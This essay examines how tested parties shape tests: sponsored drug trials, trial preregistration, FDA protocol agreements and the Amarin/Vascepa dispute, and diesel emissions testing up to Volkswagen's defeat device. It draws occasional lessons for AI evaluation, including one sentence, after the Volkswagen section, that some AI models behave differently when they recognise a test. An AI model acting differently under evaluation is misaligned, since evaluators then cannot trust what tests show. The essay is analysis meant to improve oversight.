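Company-sponsored trials tend to favour the sponsor. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) pooled the evidence in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. Manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 27 per cent more likely than others to report that the product worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Yet the sponsored studies were no worse at randomising patients and were more often properly blinded, so checking only for good procedure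 would not have revealed why their results differed.

Ramagopalan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the US registry. Industry-funded trials had 39 per cent higher odds of reporting a statistically significant primary outcome than publicly funded trials. For example, if 17 per cent of publicly funded trials had a significant result, about 22 per cent of industry-funded trials would. Changing the primary outcome after the trial ended was also associated with significant results, but the researchers did not check whether the changed outcome was the significant one.

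At least some of this has innocent explanations. Companies abandon many drugs after disappointing early tests, so the ones that reach a large trial are more likely to work. Public funders may prefer questions whose answers are harder to predict. Companies can also afford bigger trials, which are better at detecting real effects. The registry data are another reason not to blame money alone, because trials with both public and industry funding reported fewer significant results than purely public ones. That gap was no longer statistically significant once Ramagopalan and colleagues accounted for trial phase, which ranges from early safety tests to large comparisons.

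Trials that compare two companies' drugs directly are harder to explain in this way. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed such trials of newer antipsychotics, the drugs used to treat schizophrenia. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of the 42 reports they found, and the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug in 90 per cent of the sponsored comparisons. Trials of the same two drugs often reached opposite conclusions when different companies sponsored them. A company's skill at picking good drugs cannot explain that, because two drugs cannot each be better than the other for the same patients under the same conditions.

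Heres and colleagues identified several possible sources of bias, including the doses, how quickly doctors raised them, which patients could take part, and the wording of the findings. Selective publication could produce the same pattern if each company ran several fair trials and published only those that favored its own drug. Making companies publish every trial would address selective publication, but it would not help if every trial had used the wrong dose of the rival drug.

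## Did fixing trial plans in advance solve the problem?

Medicine's main remedy for outcome switching has been to make researchers record their plans publicly before they know the results. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a government registry that opened to the public in 2000. When researchers register a trial there, they state its purpose, who can take part, and its primary and secondary outcomes. The registry keeps dated copies of earlier entries, so readers can see what a sponsor has changed.

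Registration became common only when journals required it. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. Researchers starting a trial after 1 July 2005 had to register it before they enrolled the first patient. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from about 13,000 to almost 23,000.

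In 2007 Congress required sponsors to register most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest safety tests. For products already on the market, sponsors also had to post a summary of the results, usually within a year of finishing the trial. Without this second requirement, a sponsor could register a trial and, if it failed, never publish the results.

Some journals also offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's question and methods before the researchers collect data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

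### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The trials tested drugs and dietary supplements for preventing or treating heart disease.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
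| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The comparison can't show that registration stopped researchers from picking their best result. None of the earlier trials had registered before publication and all of the later ones had, so the effect of registration can't be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000.

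Ordinary care for heart patients improved between the earlier and later trials, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute also had a direct role in running nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas researchers had proposed most of the earlier ones themselves. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that other changes, which they didn't measure, probably contributed too.

Researchers used placebos about as often in both periods, so tougher comparison treatments don't explain why the later drugs failed. Unpublished failures are also an unlikely explanation, because nearly all trials of this size are published.

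The outcomes that trials measured also changed. Many of the earlier trials used a surrogate, an easier-to-observe substitute for what patients care about, such as blood pressure instead of heart attacks and deaths. Surrogates often respond to a drug sooner and more clearly. In a rough sorting of Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a surrogate as their primary outcome, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Without those trials, the share showing a benefit still falls from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the switch away from surrogates doesn't explain the drop either.

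The timing of registration is also a problem. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist. Their researchers registered them before publication, but many must have done so after the trial was under way, too late for the entry to show what they had originally planned.

The later trials' other results are the best evidence that registration mattered. Twelve of the 25 reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to present one of those measures as the main result, about half of the later trials could have reported success, close to the rate before 2000. Outcome switching could therefore have produced the earlier success rate, though nobody has shown that it did.

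### A registry entry is not an analysis plan

A registered outcome such as "depression score at eight weeks" still leaves researchers many choices. They might include everyone who started treatment or only those who finished it, fill in missing scores in one of two ways, and compare either average scores or the share of patients who recovered. Those choices allow eight analyses of one outcome. As with the 28 measures in Study 329, each extra analysis gives a useless drug another chance to produce a significant result.

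Trying several analyses until one is significant is called p-hacking. At the usual 5 per cent level, a result is significant if the estimated effect is at least 1.96 times its standard error (a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance). If researchers keep adjusting their analyses until they reach that threshold, a large body of published research can contain too many results just above it.

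In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking or publication bias (the tendency for significant results to be published more easily). Studies that also had a pre-analysis plan, which sets out in advance how the data will be analysed, showed less of both. In an earlier version of the paper, which dates the trials to 2018 to 2021, they reported this improvement in studies with a complete plan.

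They attribute this to registrations often having no analysis plan, or one too vague to constrain anyone once the data are in. This seems right, although researchers choose whether to write a full plan, and those who do may be more careful in other ways. Economists also rarely have a product to sell, so the effect could differ in company-sponsored drug trials.

### Plans that nobody checks

Even a detailed plan does little if researchers can depart from it without telling anyone. In 2021, the psychologist Aline Claesen and colleagues compared 27 studies with their plans. All had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, but only two had followed their plans exactly. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. The usual changes were to the number of participants, the rules for excluding people, and the statistical analysis.

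Some of those deviations were probably sensible, but a reader who saw the badge and did not open the plan would have assumed there were none. Reports of COVID-19 trials also rarely disclosed changes to their outcomes.

Registered reports deal with this better, because the journal's reviewers can compare the finished article with the plan the journal already has. They also remove much of the motive for p-hacking, since the researchers will be published whatever they find. In another 2021 study, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found that 44 per cent of registered reports in psychology supported the first hypothesis they tested, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary articles.

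Not all of that gap is due to the format, because many of the registered reports were attempts to repeat earlier studies, and researchers may choose to repeat findings they doubt. But psychologists are unlikely to be right 96 per cent of the time, so at least part of the gap probably comes from what ordinary articles leave out.

A guarantee of publication would help less with a drug company, which mainly wants approval and sales. The company would still gain from a favourable result and would still have chosen the question, the dose and the comparison drug.

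### How the FDA agrees a trial plan with a company

The closest precedent in medicine for a negotiated test protocol is the Special Protocol Assessment, in which a sponsor and the FDA agree on a trial's design before it starts. Congress created it in 1997 at the request of the companies. According to *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* (Valentine and Varond, 2016), companies had complained that new staff or new thinking at the agency could lead to new demands long after a trial had begun. Unlike registration, which mainly protects the public from sponsors changing their plans, the assessment also protects sponsors from such demands.

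The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), its guidance for companies, describes the process for a large drug trial:

1. The sponsor meets FDA staff to discuss the trial and what it is meant to prove, usually after smaller trials have produced some evidence that the drug works.
2. The sponsor submits a complete protocol, including a statistical plan, with specific questions for the agency. Each request covers one protocol, and a trial that has already started doesn't qualify.
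3. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days, or later if it needs advice from outside experts. If the sponsor sends revisions that nobody asked for, the FDA normally treats the request as withdrawn, and the 45 days start again.
4. The FDA sends a letter recording what it accepts and what it doesn't. Any agreement has to be in writing.

A sponsor that fails to get an agreement can revise the protocol, ask for another meeting, or run the trial anyway. The FDA will still consider the results.

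An agreement covers only the parts of the design that matter most for approval, such as who can take part, the dose, the endpoints (the outcomes that decide whether the trial has succeeded) and the planned analyses. It does not guarantee that the FDA will approve the drug if the trial succeeds, because the agency still has to weigh safety and all the other evidence. It also does not settle whether one successful trial would be enough for approval.

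Outsiders see little of the negotiation. The FDA can ask an advisory committee about a protocol, but the committee generally discusses it in private. Privacy protects trade secrets, but it usually leaves patients and independent researchers no chance to object to a poor endpoint before the trial begins.

### How far the agreement binds

Once the trial has begun, the agreement can change in two ways. The sponsor and the FDA can agree in writing to amend it, or a senior FDA official can decide that a "substantial scientific issue" that matters for judging the drug's safety or effectiveness has emerged since testing began.

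The FDA gives four examples of such an issue:

- new data that cast doubt on whether the agreed endpoint matters to patients
- new safety concerns about the drug or others like it
- a major change in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease
- false or missing information in the sponsor's original request

The FDA is also no longer bound by the agreement if the sponsor changes the endpoint or the patient population without the FDA's consent, though it may still approve the drug based on the data. Small changes to how the sponsor runs the trial usually don't affect the agreement.

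Before withdrawing, the FDA has to explain its reasons in writing and offer the sponsor a meeting. The sponsor gets another meeting after the decision and can then appeal, but the FDA still has the final say. Valentine and Varond thought the examples in a 2016 draft of the guidance, which were much the same, gave the FDA "nearly unlimited discretion".

The FDA has rarely withdrawn an agreement. Its drug centre issued more than 1,000 between 1997 and 2016 and withdrew fewer than 1 per cent. *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* (2015), a sworn statement by a senior FDA official, reports ten withdrawals out of about 1,000 agreements, with all ten withdrawals in the previous seven years.

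The low rate is only partly reassuring for a company, because the published figures don't show how often the FDA has withdrawn an agreement after the drug succeeded in its trial. That is when a company relies on the agreement. If the drug fails, the agreement hardly matters, because there is usually no approval to argue about.

### Amarin's agreement

Amarin, a drug company, makes Vascepa, a purified omega-3 fatty acid from fish oil. The drug lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. In 2012 the FDA approved it for people with very high triglycerides, who are at risk of inflammation of the pancreas. Amarin also wanted to sell it to a much larger group, people who were taking statins to lower their cholesterol but still had fairly high triglycerides. The main reason to treat these patients is to prevent heart attacks and strokes.

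On 6 July 2009, Amarin and the FDA agreed on a trial called ANCHOR, according to the judge in a later lawsuit (Engelmayer, 2015, *Amarin Pharma, Inc. et al v. United States Food & Drug Administration*). The trial's primary endpoint was the change in triglycerides over 12 weeks, a surrogate for the heart attacks and strokes the drug was supposed to prevent. Counting those events directly would take years and thousands of patients.

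Besides the surrogate evidence, the FDA required Amarin to start the longer trial, REDUCE-IT, and enrol at least half of the planned patients before applying for approval based on ANCHOR. Amarin said this condition cost it more than $100 million and delayed its application by over 16 months. The FDA and Amarin signed a separate agreement on REDUCE-IT in August 2011.

The ANCHOR trial succeeded. Triglycerides in patients on Vascepa fell by 21.5 per cent relative to the placebo group, and Amarin applied for approval in February 2013.

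By then, other companies' drugs had put the surrogate in doubt. Rosebraugh describes three trials, all in patients who were also taking statins:

| Trial | Drug added to a statin | Results became public | Fewer heart attacks and other cardiovascular events? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACCORD-Lipid | Fenofibrate | March 2010 | No significant reduction |
| AIM-HIGH (3,414 patients) | Niacin | December 2011 | No; stopped early for lack of benefit |
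| HPS2-THRIVE (25,673 patients) | Niacin, with a drug to reduce flushing | March 2013 | No |

The drugs had lowered triglycerides in all three trials. In October 2013 the FDA asked an advisory committee whether to approve Vascepa for the new group before REDUCE-IT had finished. The committee voted nine to two against. On 29 October the FDA withdrew the ANCHOR agreement, and Amarin's appeals within the agency failed. In April 2015 the FDA formally refused approval but acknowledged that Amarin had run the trial as agreed and that the drug had met its targets.

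### Was the FDA right to withdraw?

Amarin had reason to think the FDA had treated it unfairly. It had done what the agreement required and paid for a second trial as well. Fenofibrate and niacin work differently from Vascepa, so their failure did not prove that Vascepa would fail. In May 2010, two months after the first of the three disappointing trials appeared, the FDA had agreed to amendments to the ANCHOR plan that kept triglycerides as the endpoint.

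The two sides may also have understood these agreements differently. As Engelmayer described such an agreement, the FDA "must approve" a drug that meets the benchmarks. In its 2018 guidance, the FDA stated that meeting them does not guarantee approval.

But the FDA had strong reasons to withdraw from the agreement. Three disappointing trials of two kinds of drug were harder to dismiss as an exception than one would have been, and they suggested that the surrogate itself was unreliable. The FDA also applied the same reasoning to other companies. On the day it refused Amarin's application, it withdrew its approval for using two rival drugs, Niaspan and Trilipix, alongside statins. If it had honoured the ANCHOR agreement, it would have approved Vascepa on a kind of evidence that it had just stopped accepting from Amarin's competitors.

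Patients could still get the drug after the refusal, because American doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other uses. More than half of Vascepa prescriptions in the year to March 2014 were already for the group of patients for whom the FDA had declined to approve it. In the lawsuit, Engelmayer gave Amarin preliminary permission to tell doctors truthfully about the ANCHOR results.

### The longer trial and its placebo

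REDUCE-IT followed 8,179 patients for about five years. Health Canada's *Regulatory Decision Summary for Vascepa* reports the main result, that 17.2 per cent of patients on Vascepa had a heart attack, stroke or other serious cardiovascular event, compared with 22.0 per cent of those on the placebo. This is a 25 per cent reduction in risk when the timing of the events is taken into account.

So Vascepa appeared to work, but apparently not for the reason assumed in ANCHOR. Patients' triglycerides fell by about 20 per cent, yet neither their starting level nor the size of the fall predicted how much they benefited. If the FDA had approved the drug in 2013, it would have based what now looks like a good decision on a poor surrogate. The next drug to lower triglycerides by the same amount might have done nothing for patients' hearts.

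Another concern was Amarin's placebo, mineral oil, which resembles Vascepa in colour and thickness. If the oil was harmful, patients taking it would have had more heart attacks than they would on an inactive placebo, and Vascepa would look more effective than it is.

Some measurements supported this suspicion. LDL cholesterol, which statins are meant to lower, rose by about 10 per cent in the placebo group during the first year. The cardiologist Paul Ridker and colleagues later found that several signs of inflammation had also risen in that group, by 16 to 29 per cent, but had barely changed in patients on Vascepa. MDedge's *New biomarker data add concerns over REDUCE-IT trial* reports that the researchers considered the implications for the trial unclear.

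Others think the changes were too small to matter. *Do patients benefit from omega-3 fatty acids?*, for example, points out that one common marker of inflammation rose from 2.1 to 2.8 milligrams per litre in the placebo group, whereas patients in another well-known heart trial started at 4.3.

Health Canada estimated that the rise in LDL cholesterol might have increased the placebo group's risk by about 2.5 per cent, which would account for roughly a tenth of Vascepa's apparent benefit. To account for all of it, the mineral oil would have had to raise the share of patients with an event from 17.2 to 22.0 per cent, an increase of more than a quarter. That seems a large effect for a small daily dose of a common laxative, but the 2.5 per cent estimate covers only cholesterol, and Health Canada could not rule out that the oil had contributed in some way.

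The FDA similarly concluded that the change in cholesterol was unlikely to invalidate the main result, according to Healio's *FDA panel unanimously supports CV event risk reduction indication for icosapent ethyl* (2019). Its advisers voted 16 to 0 that the evidence supported approval, according to BioWorld's *Amarin gets adcom vote in favor of Vascepa to reduce CV events*, and the agency approved the new use. Amarin itself told the panel that it "could not definitively say that there was not a mineral oil effect", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA advisory committee votes unanimously in favor*.

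A trial called STRENGTH revived the argument when it tested another high-dose omega-3 drug against a corn oil placebo and found no benefit. Cleveland Clinic's *STRENGTH results prompt questions about omega-3 and cardiovascular risk* reports that 12.0 per cent of patients on the drug and 12.2 per cent on corn oil had an event. One possible reason for the different results is that the placebo in the Vascepa trial was harmful. Another is that the STRENGTH drug mixed two omega-3 fatty acids, whereas Vascepa contains only one. Because the trials differed in both drug and placebo, comparing them cannot settle which difference mattered.

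Doctors still use Vascepa, with some caution. Under American guidelines issued in 2026, they may consider it for selected patients on statins, according to the review *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*.

Mineral oil was the placebo in REDUCE-IT from the beginning, and the FDA had agreed to the protocol, so this dispute did not come from a change of plan. There was an early warning in ANCHOR, where LDL cholesterol rose by 8.8 per cent among the 227 patients who took mineral oil for 12 weeks, according to *Update of the risk assessment of mineral oil hydrocarbons in food*. Amarin published the ANCHOR results in 2012, when REDUCE-IT was already recruiting. Changing the placebo at that stage would have complicated the trial, but keeping it left a question that another five years of data could not answer.

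### Who checks whether the plan is any good?

The reforms differ most in whether anyone has to judge the plan before the study starts.

| Reform | Who judges the plan | What it controls | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public registration | Nobody has to | Unnoticed changes to the main outcomes, if readers compare the entry with the article | Vague outcomes, and the choice of analysis |
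| Duty to post results | Nobody has to | Trials that disappear after failing | Whether the trial was a fair test |
| Full analysis plan | Nobody has to | Choosing the analysis after seeing the data | Undisclosed departures from the plan |
| Registered report | The journal's reviewers | The need for an exciting result to get published | A sponsor's financial interest in the result |
| Special Protocol Assessment | The FDA | Late changes by the sponsor or the regulator | Flaws that both sides miss, and science that moves on |

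A trial can be registered, follow its analysis plan and post its results, and still be badly designed. A sponsor that registers a comparison with too high a dose of a rival drug, and then follows its plan exactly, will report a misleading result even though it discloses everything. Registered reports and the Special Protocol Assessment let someone else object to the dose while the sponsor can still change it.

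## How did cars pass emissions tests and pollute on the road, and what did regulators change?

Drug companies design their own trials, but governments set the emissions test for cars. The speeds, temperature and limits are written into law, and anyone can read them. For years, European diesel cars passed the test and then emitted several times the limit on the road. Volkswagen used illegal software to pass. Carmakers in general also tuned their cars to a test that hardly resembled ordinary driving, and much of that tuning was legal.

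The two pollutants that matter most here are carbon dioxide (CO₂) and nitrogen oxides (NOx). CO₂ warms the climate, and a car emits it in proportion to the fuel it burns. NOx damages people's lungs and comes mainly from diesel cars. The EU limits the NOx each car may emit. For diesels, the limit is 180 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard and 80 under Euro 6, which followed it. For CO₂, the EU limits the average across all the new cars a company sells.

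Before selling a new model in the EU, a carmaker needs approval from one national authority, and the approval is valid in every member state. Until 2017, the emissions part of this process was a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle.

### A gentle drive indoors

The car stood on rollers at 20 to 30 °C while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. The pattern repeated a slow urban section four times, then ended with one faster stretch. Lawmakers had last updated the cycle in 1997, and it never put much load on the engine. Air conditioning and entertainment systems stayed off.

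Using the same test cycle everywhere made results comparable, but it also let engineers design cars for that cycle. Stop-start systems, which switch the engine off when the car is stopped, saved more fuel in the test than on the road. The carmaker also supplied the car, and could pump the tyres hard, tape over gaps in the bodywork and fully charge the battery so that the engine didn't burn fuel recharging it. It could then declare a CO₂ figure up to 4 per cent lower than the laboratory had measured.

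The most valuable adjustment concerned the rollers. A car on rollers doesn't push through any air, so the laboratory has to make the rollers resist the wheels as much as air and road would. Engineers describe this resistance, called the road load, with a formula:

F = f₀ + f₁v + f₂v²

Here v is the car's speed, f₀ mostly reflects the tyres, and f₂ mostly reflects air drag. Engineers find the three coefficients by accelerating the car on a test track, putting it in neutral and timing how quickly it slows down. Suppose a car weighing 1,400 kilograms takes 8 seconds to slow from 85 to 75 km/h. The average force on it is its mass times its deceleration, or about 486 newtons. If it takes 9 seconds instead, perhaps because the track is smoother, the force is 432 newtons. The laboratory then sets the rollers' resistance 11 per cent too low at that speed, so the car burns less fuel in the test.

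Carmakers measured the road load themselves and gave the laboratory the figures. Independent organisations that repeated the measurements got higher values. The laboratory relied on the carmaker much as METR relied on OpenAI's word that it had shared its best tools, although an outsider with a car and a track can at least check a road load.

### Who carried out the test

*Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017) presents a European Parliament inquiry's findings on who did the testing. Each national authority designated companies or institutes, called "technical services", to run the tests. The carmaker chose one and paid it. The authorities could object to the choice but seldom did. Often the technical service only watched while the carmaker ran the test in its own laboratory. Carmakers part-owned some technical services, and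 some services also sold carmakers advice on how to get approval.

Carmakers could also choose among 28 national authorities, some of which interpreted the rules more flexibly than others. Authorities very rarely refused approval, because a carmaker that expected a refusal would withdraw its application. Outsiders then didn't learn of any failure, just as they would not have known if a company had quietly withdrawn from METR's Frontier Risk Report.

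The authorities and technical services denied that the payments affected their independence, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, had no concrete evidence of conflicts of interest. Manufacturers in many industries pay for their own approvals. But the inquiry also heard that a technical service might risk losing carmakers' business if it ran extra tests on its own initiative. That seems a more likely problem than falsified results, because a technical service could run the required test correctly and still have a reason not to check how cars performed outside it.

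In the United States, carmakers' fees go to the Treasury, and Congress then funds the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which is a cleaner arrangement. (Experiments in other industries have tested whether changing who pays an auditor changes what the auditor reports.)

### How far the official figures drifted

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, spent years comparing official CO₂ figures with fuel use on the road. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined records for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, from sources including fuel cards, motoring magazines and a German website where drivers log their fuel. In 2001, new cars emitted about 8 per cent more CO₂ on the road than in the test. By 2017 the gap was 39 per cent.

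Most of the official progress in those years therefore happened only in the laboratory. The estimates for real driving in this table rely on the German website:

| Average CO₂ from new EU cars | 2001 | 2017 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official figure | 170 g/km | 119 g/km | −30% |
| Estimate for real driving | 182 g/km | 163 g/km | −10% |

After the EU made its CO₂ targets mandatory in 2009, official emissions began to fall by about 3 per cent a year, compared with about 1 per cent before. The gap also tended to jump when a carmaker launched a redesigned model, as it would if engineers were fitting each new design more closely to the test. Earlier work in the series had found that neither changes in how people drive nor the growing use of biofuels explained the gap's growth.

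Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that road-load figures caused more than a third of the gap, and another that laboratory tolerances and flexibilities caused more than half. The two estimates come from separate studies and may overlap.

The gap stopped growing after 2015. Carmakers had already met that year's target, public scrutiny had increased, and they may have run out of flexibilities to exploit. Any company that reported realistic figures while the gap was growing put itself at a disadvantage, because its competitors could meet the same target more cheaply.

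The differences were much larger for NOx. Scientists at the Commission's own Joint Research Centre tested diesel cars on the road and published results from 2007 onwards. They found that the cars emitted two to four times the limit on average, and up to 14 times during parts of a trip. Each new European standard lowered the limit, but emissions on the road stayed about the same for 15 years. Most diesel cars had the problem, whoever made them.

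According to Gieseke and Gerbrandy, the technology to meet both Euro limits in real driving existed by the time they took effect. European companies were already selling diesels in the United States, where the limit was 44 milligrams per kilometre. The inquiry concluded that some companies had chosen, for economic rather than technical reasons, equipment that worked only in the test.

### Volkswagen's software

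Some of those American diesels were dirtier than they appeared. The ICCT hired researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable equipment that analyses exhaust while the car is moving. The researchers drove the cars on set routes in California, chosen to cover varied driving conditions (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014). They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, mostly on highways, according to the ICCT.

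Two of the cars were Volkswagens. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, on the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx and the other 5 to 20 times. For the worse car, that is roughly 0.7 to 1.5 grams per kilometre. The Volkswagens met the standard on the rollers at California's certification laboratory. The third car, a diesel BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so the limit was achievable for a diesel.

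Volkswagen told regulators that the high emissions had technical causes and recalled cars for a software update at the end of 2014. California tested the updated cars and found that emissions were still high. In the summer of 2015, the state and the EPA refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation, and in September the company admitted what it had done.

The cars contained a defeat device, a part or piece of software that weakens emission controls outside test conditions. Volkswagen's software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time, and air pressure. In a laboratory, the wheels spin in a known pattern for about 20 minutes while nobody steers. When the readings matched these conditions, the software turned the emission controls fully on. Otherwise it cut them back, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 40 times the standard, according to the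 EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

Running the controls all the time would have had drawbacks. One type of NOx filter burns extra fuel to clean itself periodically, and another system injects a urea solution from a tank that the owner has to refill. Volkswagen used both systems, and DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports high road emissions from cars with either one.

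The EPA first counted roughly 482,000 affected cars in the United States, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*. Cars with larger engines brought the total to about 590,000, according to European Sources Online. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of much larger settlements with owners and regulators.

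The EPA had independent funding and also tested used cars borrowed from their owners, yet it missed the software for about six years. The software presumably detected the laboratory test as easily in a used Volkswagen as in a new one. Better-paid or more independent inspectors would probably have missed it too if they had kept running the published test. Some AI models also behave differently when they appear to recognise a test, and this can happen without anyone programming them to do it.

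Experts who spoke to the inquiry generally agreed that engine software is too complex for an inspector to find a hidden switch by reading it. They had more confidence in changing the test conditions unpredictably and asking the carmaker to explain any odd results. That was roughly how the Americans had caught Volkswagen.

### Where tuning became cheating

European law had banned defeat devices for years, but its exceptions let carmakers reduce emission controls where this was necessary to protect the engine from damage and keep the car safe. Carmakers told the inquiry that they used these exceptions. Until 2016, they didn't have to describe or justify their emission strategies to the authorities, except at specified low temperatures.

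Some strategies were hard to explain as engine protection. Some cars reduced their emission controls when the air temperature fell below 17 °C, just outside the range used in the laboratory. Others did so about 20 minutes after the engine started, when the test would have ended. Very cold air can clog one common system with soot, so reducing its use below some temperature may be reasonable. But experts told the inquiry that extra technical measures could keep that system working down to about freezing point, and some companies widened their temperature ranges after the Volkswagen scandal.

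The Commission had seen evidence of this well before then. In April 2012 its scientists reported by email that a diesel car met the Euro 5 limit only between 20 and 30 °C. An official replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating". Nobody followed it up, and two senior officials later told the inquiry that they had never heard about the email. National authorities didn't search for defeat devices either. The Commission said in its defence that it had no sign that carmakers were using them, but Gieseke and Gerbrandy respond that evidence can't be found unless someone looks for it.

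When governments finally investigated, they found much suspicious behaviour but considered few cases proven. In a French programme, only 4 of 52 cars met their emissions limit outside the laboratory. Dutch officials found unusual emissions in 16 of 30 cars and a possible illegal device in one, a Volkswagen. German officials accused Fiat Chrysler of using a defeat device, but the Italian authorities that had approved the cars disagreed. When the inquiry reported in March 2017, no EU country had fined a carmaker over the affair or withdrawn an approval.

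In July 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, narrowed the engine-protection exception in three Austrian cases about Volkswagen group cars. The cars' software kept one of the emission controls fully working only between 15 and 33 °C. Volkswagen had installed that software in the update that was supposed to remove the original defeat device. The court ruled that a device which would be active for most of the year under normal driving conditions could not qualify for the exception, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

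That decision came 15 years after the EU adopted the law. Until then, a vague exception had let carmakers act as though their strategies were legal, and some may have believed they were.

### Taking the test onto the road

Regulators responded by measuring emissions in traffic. In the EU's on-road test, a car carries portable measuring equipment through town, on country roads and on a motorway. Hills, weather and traffic vary, so engineers can't tune the car to one exact pattern of speeds. They could still try to program it to detect the test, for example by sensing an open boot or the extra exhaust pressure the equipment creates.

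The Commission's scientists had concluded in November 2010 that portable equipment was good enough for a legal test. A working group began designing the test in January 2011 and planned to have it ready when Euro 6 took effect in 2014. But the limit on road emissions did not apply to new models until September 2017, or to all new cars until two years later.

The delay was partly technical, because early portable equipment was not very accurate and regulators needed results that another team could reproduce. But Gieseke and Gerbrandy also blame pressure from industry and governments' reluctance to burden carmakers after the 2008 financial crisis. More than half of the working group came from the car industry, and these members repeatedly reopened questions that others thought were settled. Between 43 and 47 people attended each of three meetings in 2016. At least 30 of them represented carmakers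 and other car businesses, while one or two came from research institutes or campaign groups.

The group accepted everyone who applied, but campaign groups couldn't afford to send people to so many technical meetings, most governments didn't bother to come, and the Commission lacked enough experts. AI evaluators could easily end up short of experts too, since developers employ many of the people who understand the models best.

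### Bargaining over the conformity factor

Portable equipment is less precise than laboratory equipment, so a car that emitted exactly the limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre might appear to emit more. Regulators therefore multiplied the limit by a "conformity factor" for the road test. With a factor of 1.5, for example, a car can emit up to 120 milligrams per kilometre.

At the time, the portable equipment added an error of about 30 per cent at most, and 18.75 per cent on average by the Commission's estimate. A factor of 1.3 would have covered the largest error. Experts also thought that carmakers needed time to fit better equipment, which could justify a higher factor for a short period.

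The Commission's first draft proposed factors towards the lower end of 1.6 to 2.2 for the first phase and of 1.2 to 1.6 for the second. The decision then went to a committee of national governments. Eleven of them strongly opposed the draft, including France, Italy, Spain, Poland and the United Kingdom, and some took a different position in public than in the committee. On 28 October 2015, less than six weeks after the EPA accused Volkswagen, the committee settled on 2.1 for the first phase and 1.5 for the second.

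| Stage | Conformity factor | NOx allowed on the road (mg/km) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euro 6 limit, with no allowance | 1.0 | 80 |
| Enough to cover the largest equipment error in 2017 | 1.3 | 104 |
| Agreed for new models from 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| Agreed for new models from 2020 | 1.5 | 120 |
| After a revision in 2018 | 1.43 | 114 |
| After a revision in 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

The first factor allowed an excess of 88 milligrams over the limit, of which measurement error could explain at most 24. The rest was a concession to carmakers. It may have been worth making to get a road test at all, and in February 2016 the European Parliament narrowly voted not to veto the deal. But the governments had included the concession in a figure that most people would take for a technical correction. An AI developer and an evaluator could do the same with a "safety margin" on a threshold, unless they said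 how much of it reflected uncertainty in the test.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which were struggling with polluted air, challenged the factors in court. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled in their favour. It held that the Commission had the power to design a test, but not to relax a limit that the Parliament and national governments had set in law. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the ruling. It held that the cities had no right to bring the case because the road-test rules did not directly affect their powers to restrict traffic.

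The higher court didn't decide whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. The only judges to consider that question had found that it had. By 2022, the more generous factor had already expired for new cars.

### Checking cars after sale

A carmaker can prepare one car carefully for a test, but it can't do the same for every car it sells. Before the reforms, most tests on cars already in use took place in the carmakers' own laboratories and followed the same 20-minute cycle. Some countries didn't test cars in use at all.

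A 2018 EU law, in force since September 2020, requires each country to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it registered the year before. A country that registered two million would have to test 50. That is not many, but carmakers no longer choose which cars are tested, and one bad result can lead to a closer look at a whole model. The Commission can now also test cars itself, order recalls across the EU, and fine a carmaker up to €30,000 per car.

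The European Commission says authorities must also check that cars in use match their official CO₂ figures. These checks could expose understated road-load figures. In January 2017 the Commission published guidance on looking for defeat devices by varying the standard test conditions in ways a carmaker can't predict.

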